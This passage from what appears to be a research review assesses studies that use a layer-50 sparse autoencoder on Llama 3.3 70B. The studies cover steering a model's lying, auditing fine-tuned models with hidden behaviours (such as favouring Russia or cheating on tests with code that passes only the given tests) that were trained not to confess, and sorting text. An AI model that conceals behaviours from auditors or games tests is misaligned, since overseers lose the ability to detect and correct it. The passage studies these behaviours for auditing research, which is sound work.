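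Layer 50 could be the wrong place to intervene if the model computes its answer in earlier layers or the lie in later ones. If there is cross-layer superposition, later blocks could also restore part of what someone removes at layer 50. Neither study tested this. Interventions with the dictionary did change the model's claims of consciousness, so layer 50 is early enough to affect at least some of what the model says about itself.

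One experiment could separate most of these explanations. A researcher would find a direction for lying at each layer without an SAE, as in the steering test proposed in the last section, but using truthful and untruthful replies from the game. They would then add or subtract these directions and measure the rate of lying. If steering at layer 50 changed the rate, the problem would be the dictionary or its labels. If steering worked only at other layers, the problem would be layer 50. If it worked only when applied at several layers together, a split feature or self-repair would become more plausible.

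### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dictionary helps someone discover a behaviour without knowing what to look for. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

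The SAE tool recorded activations at layer 50 on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active latents for each token. It left out tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and the SAE tool gave little benefit for any type of model. The best tool had a second language model write many text openings for the audited model to complete, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals.

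The SAE tool did help with one of the models trained to be sceptical of specific laws on AI. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool, which showed latents about AI governance and criticism of governments. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and its seven extra successes raise the average over all 56 models by only 0.8 points.

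In another case, the agent missed a useful clue in the latents. The behaviour it was looking for was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The tool showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool like this can therefore fail even when layer 50 holds relevant information. The dictionary may also have no latent for what fine-tuning added, because it was trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B.

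Comparing the SAE with other tools reveals little about the effect of layer depth. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words, found the scepticism about AI laws in 14 of 16 runs. They read layer 40, but they also work quite differently from an SAE. The logit lens read layer 50 and helped as little as the SAE did. Steering for honesty at layer 40 lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

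### Sorting collections of text

The most successful use of the dictionary has been to represent texts from any source, rather than to study Llama 3.3 70B's own behaviour. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had the model read texts and recorded the highest activation of each latent in each text. Every text then has one number for each of the 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 have labels. The total number of latents confirms the width worked out earlier from the file size.

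They used the numbers in four ways:

- To compare collections, they looked for latents that are active in more texts of one than of another. On collections with known differences, a language model rated how well the top five latents matched the true difference. The average was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related.
- To find unexpected connections, they looked for unrelated latents that tend to occur in the same texts. They planted ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The latents revealed the combinations, while a language model that read the texts found them only in some of ten shuffled orders.
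- To group texts by style, they kept only latents with relevant labels. Solutions to school mathematics problems then fell into groups by manner of reasoning, whereas ordinary embeddings grouped them by topic.
- To search by property, they ranked 10,000 texts at a time by the latents that matched a query. This did as well as or better than the alternatives, especially on chat replies and other text similar to the SAE's training data.

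Latents worked better than an ordinary embedding in a search for a model stuck in a repetitive loop. The embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the latents returned a text that repeats itself, because one latent responds to such repetition. At least some latents in the dictionary therefore respond to a behaviour rather than to descriptions of it, a distinction that may have mattered in the snail game.

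A comparison of ten models' replies using the latents suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than the others. A separate language model checked the replies and found a difference of 20 percentage points. Such comparisons cost an eighth to half as much as having a language model look for differences directly, and they found larger differences on average.

These tasks suit the dictionary well. Like Goodfire's tests, they need labels that predict when a latent is active, but they don't need the latent to control anything. Jiang and colleagues also wrote new labels for the most important latents and checked their conclusions against the texts. A wrong label wastes some of their time, but in a steering experiment it can lead to a wrong conclusion.

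### Which findings depend on layer 50

The main finding on self-correction doesn't depend on the dictionary. McKenzie and colleagues also steered with vectors made from the titles of Wikipedia articles, by taking the activations at the steering layer and subtracting their average. With these vectors, Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself successfully in 3.6% of 278 replies (95% confidence interval 2.0–6.5%), compared with 3.8% for the SAE latents. This method could also compare steering at layers 33 and 50 more fairly, because each vector would be added at the layer it came from.

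Sorting text probably doesn't need layer 50 in particular either. Jiang and colleagues included Goodfire's dictionary for the 8B model in their search tests, but it comes from almost the same relative depth as the 70B dictionary, so comparing the two can't show the effect of depth. Goodfire had expected an early or late layer to be better for classifying text, and nobody has yet tried sorting text with a dictionary from one.

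DeLeeuw and colleagues also gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama 3.3 70B and compared the latents on prompts where it made the trade with those on prompts where it refused. Plots of the latents' activity showed two groups, and the pattern was similar with the 8B dictionary. However, the prompts differed in wording, so the latents may have separated the prompts rather than the decisions. With 65,536 latents and 149 prompts, chance alone can also produce large differences. A better test would be to use the latents to predict the decision on new prompts and compare the results with those of a probe on the raw activations.

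The conflicting results on deception are the ones that might depend on layer 50, because each study steered only with this dictionary. Even a large effect at layer 50 doesn't show whether steering at layer 33 or 66 would have produced the same answers. Berg and colleagues could repeat their experiment with directions from several layers, and with random latents at the same strengths.
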